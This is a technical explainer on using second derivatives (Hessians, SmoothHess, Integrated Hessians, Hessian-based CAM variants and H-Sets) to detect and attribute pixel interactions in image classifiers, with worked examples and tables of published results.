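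In all five 3D examples shown from a network that recognises motorbikes, the light, front wheel and middle frame had a positive interaction. The handle, front wheel and front frame usually had a negative one, although motorbikes have all three. A negative dividend like this may only correct for redundancy, and it is hard to see what human concept it would represent.

The group has since become more cautious. Ren, Gao and colleagues replaced "symbolic concepts" in their title with "interaction primitives". They explicitly set aside how people think and ask only whether a small set of patterns can account for a network's outputs on masked inputs.

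## How does a Hessian reveal interacting pixels?

To measure every dividend, researchers have to cut an image into about ten parts, which hides any interaction between pixels in the same part. Second derivatives are taken with respect to single pixel values and don't require masking.

The first derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the classifier's output with respect to feature i. Differentiating this slope with respect to another feature j gives the mixed second derivative,

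Hᵢⱼ = ∂²F / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ,

which measures how quickly the effect of i changes as j changes. This is the Hessian entry that was 4 for f = 4·x₁·x₂ and 0 for the additive model g. The diagonal of the Hessian shows how each feature's own effect curves. Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, define an interaction effect as this mixed derivative, and they differentiate again to get interactions of order three and above.

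### From second derivatives to dividends

The dividend of a pair compares four masked images, while the mixed derivative describes a single point. Integration connects the two. Hold all other features at the baseline, and write F(s, t) for the output when feature i has the value s and feature j has the value t. With j at its full value, raising i from its baseline value rᵢ to xᵢ changes the output by

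F(xᵢ, xⱼ) − F(rᵢ, xⱼ) = ∫ ∂F/∂s (s, xⱼ) ds.

The same equation holds with j at its baseline value rⱼ. Subtracting that second equation from the first leaves the alternating sum on the left, which is the dividend. On the right is the integral of the difference between two slopes, one with j at xⱼ and one with j at rⱼ. That difference is itself an integral of the mixed derivative, so

d(ij) = ∫∫ Hᵢⱼ(s, t) dt ds,

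where s runs from rᵢ to xᵢ and t runs from rⱼ to xⱼ. The dividend is the mixed derivative added up over a rectangle with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite one.

For f with a mid-grey baseline, the rectangle is a square of area ¼, and 4 × ¼ gives the dividend of 1 found earlier. Under the same identity, a pixel already at its baseline value shows no interaction because the rectangle has no width. Holding the features in a set C at their input values instead of their baseline values gives Δᵢⱼ(C), the joint effect in that context.

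### Reading the Hessian only at the input

Computing the integral for every pair would be slow, so the simplest methods evaluate the Hessian once, at the photograph. This changes what they measure, because all the other pixels are visible. In the hummingbird game, v = a + b + 3ab + abc, the mixed derivative for beak and wing is 3 + c. At the full image, the flower is visible (c = 1), so the derivative is 4, whereas the dividend is 3.

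The mixed derivative at a single point can also be misleading about the interaction across the rectangle. The function 4·min(1, x₁ + x₂) has the same outputs as the redundant model h at all four corners, so its pair also has a dividend of −4. But at the input (1, 1), the mixed derivative is −4 for h and 0 for the other function, which is flat there. Conversely, the function x₁·(1 − x₁)·x₂ is 0 at all four corners and so has no dividends, but its mixed derivative at (1, 1) is −1.

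The Hessian at the input has the advantage of not needing a baseline, but its entries depend on the units of the pixel values. Storing pixels as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every mixed derivative by 65,025, while the dividends stay the same. A threshold for a "strong" interaction in the Hessian is therefore meaningful only if the pixel scale is given.

### Local and global tests

The Hessian at one photograph is a local test. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, use a global one, which asks whether two features interact anywhere in the data:

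E[ (∂²F / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)² ] > 0,

where E is the average over the data. If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, so is its integral over every rectangle, and rearranging the alternating sum gives

F(xᵢ, xⱼ) = F(xᵢ, rⱼ) + [ F(rᵢ, xⱼ) − F(rᵢ, rⱼ) ].

The first part doesn't depend on xⱼ and the second doesn't depend on xᵢ, so the function has no interaction between them.

Squaring the mixed derivative prevents positive and negative values from cancelling. For example, a smooth version of the majority vote is ab + bc + ac − 2abc, and its mixed derivative for a and b is 1 − 2c. If c is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this derivative averages 0, but its square averages ⅓. Mehrotra and colleagues state the condition without the square, which would miss this interaction.

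Friedman and Popescu built their models mostly from if–then rules, which produce flat steps with no useful derivatives, so they measured how much of a pair's average effect remained after subtracting each feature's separate average effect. They also warn that when inputs are highly correlated, even a very accurate model can contain interactions that are absent from the relationship it models. This probably happens in image classifiers, because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated. Such an interaction is really part of the classifier, but it is poor evidence about what distinguishes birds from other objects.

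Global tests suit tabular data, where a column such as "age" has the same meaning in every row. A pixel position may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next, so image methods mostly use the local test. They often leave the mixed derivative unsquared to keep its sign. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025) takes the global approach for tabular data, averaging the absolute value of the mixed derivative over a dataset.

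### What a Hessian costs

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its Hessian has about 2.3·10^10 entries. At four bytes each, they take up about 90 GB. The matrix is symmetric, so only half of it has to be stored, but even half is more than most graphics cards can hold in memory.

Computing one row of the Hessian takes far less computation and memory than computing the full matrix. Row i contains the interactions of feature i with every other feature, and it is the gradient of the single number ∂F/∂xᵢ. The software computes the ordinary gradient with a backward pass through the network, picks out entry i, and differentiates that entry with a further pass. The resulting row takes up 0.6 MB.

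The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) estimates that multiplying a Hessian by any vector takes about 12 times as much computation as evaluating the function, regardless of the number of inputs. If the vector picks out one feature, the product is that feature's row of the Hessian. In a benchmark published on ICLR Blogposts, computing a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as computing a gradient for three networks written in the software library JAX, and four to five times as long for two of them in another library, PyTorch. The benchmark differentiated with respect to the networks' weights instead of their inputs, but the procedure is the same.

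The whole Hessian of one photograph would take about 450,000 gradient computations at three gradients per row, whereas Archipelago's pair detector would need about 23 billion model calls at the same resolution. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) estimated that sampling the Shapley interaction index for all pairs of 500 features would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs, and found that Hessian-based methods scaled much better.

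### Why ReLU networks have no curvature

Many image classifiers, including the ResNet and VGG families, use the ReLU unit, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink. A network of these units divides the space of possible images into many regions, and within each region the logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The Hessian is therefore zero inside every region and doesn't exist on the borders.

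ReLU networks can still have interactions. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 if both features are 1 and 0 if either is 0, so the pair has a dividend of 1. The mixed derivative is zero everywhere except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the whole interaction comes from that jump.

The double-integral identity fails here because it assumes a smooth function. Sarpong and Commey list the same assumption for Integrated Hessians, a method that adds up second derivatives between the baseline and the input.

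Explaining the loss or the class probability instead of the logit produces a non-zero Hessian, because the softmax is curved. But Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) proved in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* that when there are many classes and the classifier is confident, the Hessian of the loss is close to a constant times gᵢ·gⱼ, where g is the gradient. Any two pixels with large gradients then appear to interact, so the Hessian shows little that an ordinary saliency map doesn't.

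Vision transformers usually avoid the problem because they use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Lerman and colleagues trained networks with GELU for some of their tests to avoid it too, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to explain an existing ReLU network.

### Smoothing each neuron with SoftPlus

One repair is to replace every ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus,

s(z) = (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)),

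which rounds off the kink. The larger β is, the closer the curve is to ReLU. Janizek and colleagues make this swap after training and keep all the weights, so the network needs no retraining.

In the example above, replacing ReLU with SoftPlus at β = 10 gives the pair a dividend of 0.86, which approaches the true value of 1 as β grows. The mixed derivative at the input (1, 1) alone is a much less reliable measure. It falls from 0.20 at β = 1 to 0.0005 at β = 10, because a sharper curve concentrates the interaction near the crease and leaves almost none elsewhere.

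A deep network applies many smoothed ReLUs in sequence, so it is hard to predict how a given β will change the output. Mehrotra and colleagues found that SoftPlus produced noisy interaction patterns and chose another function. The formula they print is an odd replacement, since it approximates the slope of ReLU instead of ReLU itself, and it jumps from 1 to 0 at z = 0.

### Smoothing the whole function with SmoothHess

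*SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) smooths the network's output without changing its neurons. It defines a function h(x) as the average of F(x + δ), where δ is Gaussian noise added to every pixel value, and uses the Hessian of h to measure interactions.

Averaging the Hessians of the noisy images would not work, because each of them is zero. Torop and colleagues instead use a version of Stein's lemma, a result from statistics that needs only gradients. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the estimate from n noisy images is

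Hᵢⱼ ≈ (1/n) Σ δᵢ·gⱼ / σ²,

where the sum runs over the noisy images, δᵢ is the noise added to feature i, and gⱼ is the slope with respect to feature j at the noisy image. A finite sample gives slightly different values for Hᵢⱼ and Hⱼᵢ, so the method averages the two.

The formula measures how much the slope for j tends to rise when the noise makes i brighter. It estimates the coefficient in a regression of gⱼ on δᵢ. For f = 4·x₁·x₂, the slope with respect to x₂ is 4·(x₁ + δ₁). Multiplying by δ₁ and averaging gives 4σ², and dividing by σ² gives 4, the correct Hessian entry. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), some noisy inputs land on the flat side of the crease, where the slopes are 0, and others land on the sloping side, where they are 1. Inputs with a large δ₁ land on the sloping side more often, so the estimate is positive even though the Hessian is zero at each noisy input.

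A one-dimensional version shows why the formula is exact on average. The first derivative of h is

h′(x) = ∫ F′(z)·q(z − x) dz,

where q is the density of the noise. In this integral, x appears only inside q. Differentiating again therefore requires the derivative of q, which is q·(z − x)/σ², and never the second derivative of F. Since z − x is the noise δ, the result is the average of F′(x + δ)·δ/σ². Torop and colleagues prove the general version for any function whose steepness has an upper limit, which includes ReLU networks.

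Averaging the same gradients without the factor δᵢ/σ² gives SmoothGrad, an older method for making saliency maps less noisy. One set of noisy images therefore provides both the gradient and the Hessian of h.

### How well SmoothHess works

Torop and colleagues first trained a small ReLU network on the function K·x₁·x₂, where K is 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around the origin. A method that weights all directions equally should give an interaction of (5 + 3 + 12 − 10)/4 = 2.5 at the origin. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 at all but the lowest noise levels, while the SoftPlus Hessian reached 2.5 only in a narrow range of β. This supports the claim that Gaussian smoothing treats directions evenly. However, this single number doesn't match the interaction in any of the quadrants and has the wrong sign for one of them.

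Their main test measured how well a gradient and a Hessian predict the output for nearby images. They approximated the network around an image x by

F(x + u) ≈ F(x) + g·u + ½·uᵀHu,

and calculated the average squared error for random changes u up to a certain length, or radius. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (FMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). The table gives the errors for the logit of the predicted class at a radius of 0.25, in millionths.

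| Prediction based on | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothHess and SmoothGrad | 0.96 | 0.65 | 980 |
| Hessian and gradient with SoftPlus | 1.2 | 0.96 | 2,100 |
| SmoothGrad only | 4.5 | 3.0 | 13,000 |
| Ordinary gradient | 4,200 | 3,800 | 300,000 |

On CIFAR10, the error was 0.00098 with SmoothHess, 0.0021 with SoftPlus and 0.013 with SmoothGrad alone. Smoothing the gradient reduced the error by a factor of about 23, and adding the Hessian reduced it by another factor of 13. SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, radius and output (a logit or an internal neuron). Torop and colleagues tried only three noise levels for SmoothHess but more than 100 values of β for SoftPlus, so tuning doesn't explain SmoothHess's lead.

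The CIFAR10 comparison with SoftPlus is less certain than it appears in the table. It used 100 test images, and the standard deviation of the SmoothHess errors was almost five times their mean, so a few images probably had a large influence. Repeating the comparison with a larger network, ResNet101, gave more consistent errors, averaging 0.00013 for SmoothHess and 0.00037 for SoftPlus.

The test evaluates the gradient and the whole Hessian together, including the diagonal, so it doesn't check whether any particular pair of pixels interacts. It also covers only tiny changes to the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.25 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR10 image alters each by about 0.0045, which is about one of the 255 brightness steps. Masking a pixel usually changes it far more, so a good result is weak evidence about dividends.

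Torop and colleagues also used the approximation to design adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image meant to alter the classifier's prediction. With attacks of size 0.2 on CIFAR10, the prediction stayed the same for 38.5% of images when they used SmoothHess and SmoothGrad together, and for 42% when they used SmoothGrad alone. A quadratic approximation can be misleading when the change is large, and at size 1.0 SmoothGrad alone did better, with the prediction staying the same for 0% of images compared with 4.5% for the combination.

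### Saturation and the smoothing scale

The Hessian at an input is a poor measure of interactions when the network's output has saturated, meaning that small changes to the input no longer affect it. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on, and low when both or neither are. The output is flat around all four inputs, so the Hessian is zero at each of them even though the features interact.

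Saturation can make a Hessian understate interactions, so Mehrotra and colleagues use the Hessian only to detect interacting pixels, not to score them. Saturation can still hide an interaction, because a pair with a Hessian entry of zero will not pass the detection threshold.

SmoothHess can detect an interaction in a flat region if the noise is strong enough to reach the nearest crease. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the crease is about 0.71 from the input (1, 1). Noise with σ = 0.5 gives a mixed derivative of 0.21, while σ = 0.1 gives almost 0.

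For an image with d values, the length of the noise is close to σ·√d, so Torop and colleagues suggest setting σ to the radius of interest divided by √d. For CIFAR10 and a radius of 1, this gives σ = 0.018. But σ is also the typical distance that the noise moves an image in any single direction, so the noise would not reach a crease 0.71 away. Raising σ to 0.5 would let it reach the crease but would also obscure the photograph, and the classifier may behave very differently on such noisy images than on normal ones.

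The smoothing scale can change the sign of an interaction. In another test, Torop and colleagues trained a network on data where two features had an interaction of 1 within a distance of 1.2 from the origin and −5 further out. As they raised σ, the SmoothHess estimate moved from about 1 towards −5. Both values are correct, but at different distances, so a report of an interaction should include the smoothing scale.

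SoftPlus has no equally simple rule for choosing β. The best β for predicting logits at a radius of 0.25 was 400 for the MNIST network and 11.5 for the CIFAR10 network, so a value that suits one classifier may be badly wrong for another.

Weak noise also requires more samples. Each term in the estimate contains the noise divided by σ², so its random error grows in proportion to 1/σ, and halving σ requires about four times as many noisy images for the same accuracy. Torop and colleagues found that using every noise pattern twice, once added and once subtracted, can speed up convergence. The part of the gradient that is the same in both images cancels out, leaving only the change in gradient that the method is meant to measure.

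### Large images and later work

SmoothHess adds up a full matrix of products for every noisy image, so its memory and computing time grow with the square of the number of pixel values. Torop and colleagues call this its main limitation and suggest estimating only the Hessian's strongest patterns (its top eigenvectors).

A single row of the Hessian is much easier to compute. It requires only the noise in one feature and the gradient of each noisy image, and the same gradients can be reused for any other row. A SoftPlus Hessian requires a new backward pass for each row. Adding up the entries between two superpixels also reduces the output. Torop and colleagues did this for three CIFAR10 photographs and found, for example, a positive interaction between a car's side mirror and its front wheel. They computed the full Hessian first, which is feasible for images of this size.

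Some later papers use second derivatives without solving the problem of scale. Najafi and colleagues use SoftPlus and mention SmoothHess as a possible replacement. They tested their method mainly on small networks with tabular data and acknowledge that the full Hessian may be impossible to compute with many features. Butler and colleagues extend the theory of integrated mixed derivatives to interactions of order three. H-Sets, however, which Mehrotra and colleagues published in 2026, works on full-size photographs because it computes the Hessian row of one starting pixel at a time and builds a set from the pixels that interact with that pixel.

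## How are second derivatives turned into attributions and heat maps?

A Hessian entry is a rate of change, not the number of logit points that a pair of pixels accounts for. Some explanation methods convert these rates into scores for pairs. Others use them only to adjust the scores of single pixels, so the finished map doesn't show which pixels interact.

### Integrated Gradients applied twice

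The IG score of feature i, written φᵢ, depends on the values of all the features. It is therefore a function of the image, and IG can explain it like any other output. Janizek and colleagues call the result Integrated Hessians. The score Γᵢⱼ is what IG gives to feature j when the output being explained is φᵢ, so it measures how much of i's importance depends on j. For two different features,

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · Hᵢⱼ( x′ + αβ(x − x′) ) dα dβ.

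The factor α comes from differentiating φᵢ. At a point a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, a change in xⱼ is scaled by α. The factor β comes from the second use of IG, which scales (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) to β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) along the path from the baseline to the input. The self-term Γᵢᵢ has an integral of the same form, plus a similar integral of the ordinary gradient.

Because IG is complete, row i of the matrix adds up to φᵢ, and the whole matrix adds up to F(x) − F(x′).

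Every point in the double integral lies on the straight line from baseline to input, so substituting u = αβ reduces it to a single integral along that line, in which Hᵢⱼ has the weight u·ln(1/u). This weight is zero at both ends and largest about 37% of the way from baseline to input, so Integrated Hessians can detect an interaction even when the output has saturated.

### The exclusive-or example

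The function x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂ is the exclusive or, which outputs 1 if exactly one feature is on and 0 otherwise. For the input (1,1) and the baseline (0,0), the derivative with respect to either feature along the path is 1 − 2t. This averages 0, so IG gives both features 0 and the map is blank, just as it is for the baseline image.

The mixed derivative is −2 everywhere and αβ averages ¼, so the off-diagonal entries, Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁, are both −0.5. Each row must add up to 0, so the self-terms are both +0.5. In a network that Janizek and colleagues trained on this function, the off-diagonal entries were −5.48 and the self-terms were +5.48.

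The dividends are 1 for each feature and −2 for the pair. The off-diagonal entries together contain only half of that −2. The other half goes into the self-terms, reducing each main effect from 1 to 0.5. The same happens in the earlier two-feature models.

| Function | Dividends (x₁, x₂, pair) | IG scores | Each self-term | Each off-diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 4·x₁·x₂ | 0, 0, 4 | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
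| g = 2·x₁ + 2·x₂ | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| h = 4·x₁ + 4·x₂ − 4·x₁·x₂ | 4, 4, −4 | 2, 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Exclusive or | 1, 1, −2 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Integrated Hessians distinguishes f, g and h, which IG could not do, but it gives each feature in f a self-term of 1 even though f has no main effects. With a zero baseline, IG divides a product of k different features equally among them. Integrated Hessians applies IG twice, so it spreads the product equally over k² cells of the matrix. The self-terms together get 1/k of the total, which is half for two features and a third for three.

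Janizek and colleagues describe the self-term as the main effect that remains after subtracting all interactions. This description is right for a feature with no interactions, but other features can have a non-zero self-term without having any effect alone. They acknowledge that the Shapley–Taylor index has an axiom against crediting an interaction to its members. Their own scores are instead directly linked to IG, and they consider the choice between these properties subjective.

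Looking only along one line can also miss an interaction completely. The function (x₁ − x₂)⁴ has the same outputs as the exclusive or at all four corners, so it has the same dividends. But its first and second derivatives are 0 everywhere on the path from (0,0) to (1,1), where the two features are equal, so all four entries of its matrix are 0.

### Simulated tests and running times

In 2021, Janizek and colleagues tested how well the method ranks feature pairs, using artificial data with ten features. Each label was a weighted sum of 20 interactions, drawn from the 45 possible pairs. Masking two features would remove their main effects too, so the researchers removed an interaction by multiplying its part of the label by random noise and retraining the network. The error should rise faster for a method with a better ranking as they remove interactions from the top of its list.

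Integrated Hessians was tested on five kinds of interaction, including products, maxima and cosines. It did better on all five than Archipelago's detector, the Hessian at the input and two other fast methods. It tied with the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index. This is good evidence that it ranks pairs well, but it doesn't test how the method divides attribution between self-terms and pairs, because halving every pair's score would leave the ranking unchanged.

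Janizek and colleagues found that the method usually needs about 50 points along the path, and it needed fewer than 300 in every problem they tried. By their count, it takes more passes through the network than Archipelago's detector. In practice, it was faster than several such methods when there were 500 features, because graphics cards can compute the parts of a Hessian in parallel. They noted in the 2020 version of the paper that it was slower with only a few features.

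For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, the Hessian has 150,528 rows, so computing it at 50 points would mean computing about 7.5 million rows. Janizek and colleagues applied the method to film reviews and cancer-drug data. They left images to future work, suggesting that methods for larger groups of features might suit images better because single pixels mean little.

### CAFO and CASO

*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* avoids computing pair scores. Its two methods, CAFO and CASO (context-aware first-order and second-order interpretation), look for a small change to the photograph that would most increase the classifier's loss. The loss here is −log p, where p is the probability of the predicted class. CASO chooses the change Δ that maximizes

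g·Δ + ½·ΔᵀHΔ − λ₁·Σ|Δᵢ| − λ₂·ΣΔᵢ²,

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss. The λ₁ penalty favours changing few pixels, and the λ₂ penalty keeps the changes small. CAFO leaves out the Hessian term. In both methods, the heat map shows the absolute size of each change.

The paper presents the λ₁ penalty as a way to score features in groups. In CAFO, however, the objective is a sum of separate terms, one for each pixel value, and the best change is

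Δᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − λ₁, 0) / (2λ₂).

CAFO's map is an ordinary gradient map with λ₁ subtracted from every value and the small values set to zero. Whether a pixel appears depends only on its own gradient, so CAFO doesn't detect interactions. CASO does use them, because its Hessian term makes the benefit of changing one pixel depend on the changes to others.

The researchers set λ₁ separately for each photograph, preferring maps in which at least 75% of the pixels were zero. They judged the results by eye and found them less noisy than other saliency maps, with more of the highlighting on the object. Setting three quarters of the pixels to zero would make most maps look less noisy, so this visual comparison is weak evidence that the maps describe the classifier better. The H-Sets paper of 2026 later gave numerical scores for both methods.

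### When the Hessian changes the map

To isolate the Hessian's effect, the researchers set λ₁ to zero. CASO's solution is then

Δ = (2λ₂·I − H)⁻¹·g,

where I is the identity matrix. Compared with the plain gradient, this enlarges the parts that lie along the Hessian's strongest directions, its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If the gradient already lies along the strongest one, it only becomes longer. The map looks the same, since the software rescales the brightness anyway.

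In a ReLU network the logits have no curvature, so the softmax supplies the whole Hessian of the loss:

H = W·(diag(p) − p·pᵀ)·Wᵀ.

Here p lists the class probabilities, and each column of W is the gradient of one class's logit. Suppose there are c classes, the predicted class has nearly all the probability, and the others share the rest equally. Then one eigenvalue of the middle matrix is about c times as large as each of the other non-zero eigenvalues. With 1,000 classes, a single direction dominates, and it is nearly parallel to the gradient.

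The whole Hessian H also shrinks towards zero as the predicted class's probability approaches 1. The researchers set λ₂ to 10 plus half the largest eigenvalue, so 2λ₂ never falls below 20 and eventually becomes much larger than H's eigenvalues. With only two classes, the maps match at any confidence, because both g and H depend on the same difference between the two logit gradients.

In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the convolutional network ResNet-50, CAFO and CASO produced nearly identical maps when the classifier was confident and noticeably different ones when it was not. SE-ResNet-50, which has some smooth units, showed the same trend. Decomposing the Hessian took about 4.2 seconds, so computing time was not the main obstacle.

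The paper conjectures that CASO is more faithful at low confidence, but doesn't test this. For ResNet-50, any difference between the maps comes from competition between classes in the softmax, not from pixels that combine within one logit.

### Pairs of locations inside the network

Differentiating with respect to a feature map also reduces the size of the problem. A convolutional network gradually turns a photograph into a coarse grid, often 7×7 in its last layers, with a list of numbers called channels at each location. A 7×7 grid has 49 locations, which form only 1,176 pairs.

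Grad-CAM makes a heat map from this grid. It gives each channel a weight, the channel's average gradient over all locations, and adds up the weighted channels at each location. Hessian-CAM, which Lerman and colleagues introduced, asks how location i's importance changes when the features at location j change. In the version that they found worked at least as well as the full Grad-CAM formula, the score is

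Sᵢⱼ = Σ xᵢₚ · ∂²F / ∂xᵢₚ∂xⱼₘ,

where xᵢₚ is the value of channel p at location i, and the sum runs over all channels p and m. They square the result, which hides its sign, and add the scores for the two directions. Taylor-CAM continues to third and higher derivatives to score larger groups of locations.

The second derivatives of a logit with respect to the last feature map of a standard ResNet are all zero. The network averages each channel of that map over the grid (global average pooling) and calculates the logit as a weighted sum of the averages. The logit is therefore additive across locations, and any interactions between parts of the photograph arise in earlier layers. To get around this, Lerman and colleagues replaced the pooling layer of a ResNet-50 with further layers and trained the modified network, so they were explaining that network rather than the original classifier.

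Their main test used a network that answers questions about six coloured shapes, such as which shape is closest to the green square. For each question, they took 20 images on which the network answered correctly and checked whether each method's top choice included both relevant objects.

| Question | Taylor-CAM | Grad-CAM (top two locations) | GLIDER, an earlier interaction method |
|---|---|---|---|
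| Closest shape | 90% | 35% | 60% |
| Furthest shape | 55% | 50% | 35% |
| Number of objects with the same shape | 60% | 40% | 45% |

The result for the closest shape is convincing, but the difference between 55% and 50% comes from a single image. The network also compares pairs of regions by design, so it is an easy case for a method that looks for pairs. In a separate test, ten people saw only the highlighted pairs and guessed which of the three questions the network had answered. They were right 48% to 76% of the time with Taylor-CAM, and 14% to 44% with Grad-CAM.

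Taylor-CAM also exposed a shortcut in a network that Lerman and colleagues trained to answer "stop" if an image contained both a car (a rectangle) and a yield sign (a red triangle). The network sometimes compared the cars only with each other. Every object had a different colour, so if no car was red, the red object had to be a sign.

Redundancy can cause Taylor-CAM to miss interactions. If the two circles furthest from a pink square are both blue, changing the furthest one doesn't change the answer to "What colour is the furthest circle?", so the method may miss that circle's interaction with the square.

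### ShapleyCAM

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, uses the Hessian to improve a score for single locations. The players are the locations of a feature map, and a coalition keeps the features at some locations and sets the rest to zero. Cai approximates the output by a second-order Taylor expansion around the complete feature map x. The Shapley value of location j then has a simple formula:

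Shapley(j) ≈ g·xⱼ − ½·xᵀHxⱼ,

where xⱼ keeps only the features at location j.

For the model f at (1,1), the gradient is 4 for both features, so multiplying gradients by feature values gives each feature a score of 4. The total of 8 is twice the model's output, because this calculation counts the joint effect twice. The Hessian term subtracts 2 from each score, which leaves the correct Shapley values of 2 and 2. For the exclusive or, it raises both scores from −1 to 0. ShapleyCAM uses interactions to divide the credit correctly, but it is still a marginal-effect method.

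ShapleyCAM needs only the product of the Hessian with x, which takes one extra backward pass. It took 40 minutes on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, compared with 30 for Grad-CAM. Like Grad-CAM, it averages each channel's weight over all locations, so its scores are generally no longer Shapley values. The variant ShapleyCAM-H keeps a separate weight for each location.

Cai tested these methods on 12 networks with six metrics. The summary metric, ADCC, combines three of the others into a score out of 100. A map scores higher if dimming the pixels it marks as unimportant preserves the classifier's confidence, if the map changes little when the method is applied to the dimmed image, and if it highlights a small area. The table gives some of the ADCC scores.

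| Network and layer | Random weights | Grad-CAM | ShapleyCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, before pooling | 48.77 | 78.64 | 78.77 |
| ResNet-50, last convolution | 47.92 | 78.53 | 78.59 |
| VGG-16, last convolution | 41.91 | 43.60 | 76.20 |
| EfficientNet-B0, last convolution | 49.96 | 77.54 | 76.22 |
| Swin-B, normalization layer in last block | 48.24 | 27.44 | 48.44 |

At the layer before pooling, ShapleyCAM beat Grad-CAM on all 12 networks, but only by 0.05 to 0.15 points. A small gain is expected there. Cai explains the sum of the logit and the log-probability, but in most of these networks the logit is additive across locations at that layer, so only the log-probability contributes to the Hessian.

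The large gain on VGG-16 is harder to interpret. Grad-CAM was barely better than random weights on that layer, and the variant with separate weights hardly improved when Cai added the Hessian (from 48.62 to 48.66). On the three vision transformers tested besides Swin-B, ShapleyCAM also improved on Grad-CAM at the normalization layer but scored below random weights.

On ResNet-18, the choice of output mattered more than the Hessian by one measure, the share of photographs whose dimmed version raised the classifier's confidence. Replacing the logit with Cai's combined score in Grad-CAM increased this share from 24% to about 34%, and adding the Hessian increased it by another 0.15 percentage points. Cai also warns that a map with equal weight on nearly every pixel can score almost perfectly on three of the six metrics.

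### Linking regions of two images

Pair scores are well suited to visual search, where a network finds photographs similar to a query. A heat map can show that a person and a dog both contributed to a match, but not that the person in the query matched the person in the result and the dog matched the dog. Hamilton and colleagues treat the locations in both images as players and the similarity score as the payoff. Their matrix of pair scores has a row for each location in the query and a column for each location in the result.

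For a network that averages its feature maps and multiplies the averages together, the score for query location i and result location j is

(1/n²) · Σ (xᵢ꜀ − aᵢ꜀)(yⱼ꜀ − bⱼ꜀), summed over channels c,

where n is the number of locations in each image, x and y are the two feature maps, and a and b are their baselines. This is exactly the pair's dividend. Many search systems use cosine similarity instead, which also divides by the length of each average and so creates larger interactions. For those systems, Hamilton and colleagues estimated the scores by regression or applied Integrated Hessians to the feature maps.

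In 2021 they tested the matrices by choosing an object in the query, finding its counterpart in the result and hiding everything else. With Integrated Hessians, the remaining similarity on the Pascal VOC dataset was 0.48 to 0.74 across four networks. The simple formula gave the same range, and regression on superpixels did slightly better, at 0.54 to 0.77. The advantage of Integrated Hessians over the simple formula was that its scores came closer to adding up to the total similarity.

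### From pairs to one number per pixel

The outputs of these methods differ in whether a reader can see the pairs.

| Method | Output | Shows which parts interact? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | Matrix of feature pairs | Yes |
| CAFO | Change to the image, drawn as a heat map | No |
| CASO | Change to the image, drawn as a heat map | No, though interactions affect it |
| Hessian-CAM | Scores for pairs of locations | Yes |
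| ShapleyCAM | Heat map | No, though interactions affect it |
| Second-order visual search | Matrix linking two images | Yes |

A heat map needs one number per feature, so each row of the matrix must be combined into a single score. Summing a full row of Integrated Hessians gives the same score as IG despite the extra computation, so f, g and h again have identical maps and the exclusive or has a blank one.

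Leaving out the self-terms works better. Each feature then scores 1 in f, 0 in g and −1 in h. But a pixel that interacts positively with one neighbour and negatively with another can still score 0. Summing the absolute values of the interactions prevents this, though it also gives f and h the same scores.

Reducing the interactions to one total per feature loses the information about which features interact with each other. With all four features set to 1 and a zero baseline, x₁·x₂ + x₃·x₄ and x₁·x₃ + x₂·x₄ give every feature the same total, although the interacting pairs are different. A viewer can recover the pairs by looking at one row of the interaction matrix at a time, which means choosing a location and colouring the others by how strongly they interact with it. This takes 49 maps for a 7×7 grid, but 150,528 for the individual pixel values of a 224×224 colour image.

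## How can interacting pairs be grown into larger pixel sets?

A full matrix of interacting pairs is too large to read at pixel resolution, so H-Sets (Mehrotra and colleagues, CVPR 2026) groups interacting pixels into a few large sets. A 2024 workshop paper, *Hessian Sets*, had already combined the Hessian with segmentation software, but it covered only pairs and gave preliminary results on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The 2026 version added the step that grows pairs into larger sets.

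### From one pixel to a set

A feature in H-Sets is one colour value of one pixel. The detection stage works like this:

1. Segment Anything (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation model, divides the photograph into regions called masks.
2. IG ranks the features. The highest-ranked feature that lies in a mask becomes the seed.
3. The software computes the seed's row of the Hessian and keeps every feature whose entry is above a threshold μ, which is 0.5 by default.
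4. These features join the seed's set, strongest first, until the set has ν members. The limit ν is 2,000 on ImageNet and 3,000 on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs.
5. If the set still has room, the new members act as seeds themselves, and their Hessian rows supply more candidates.
6. The method then discards the mask that contained the first seed and starts another set from the best remaining feature. It stops after five sets.

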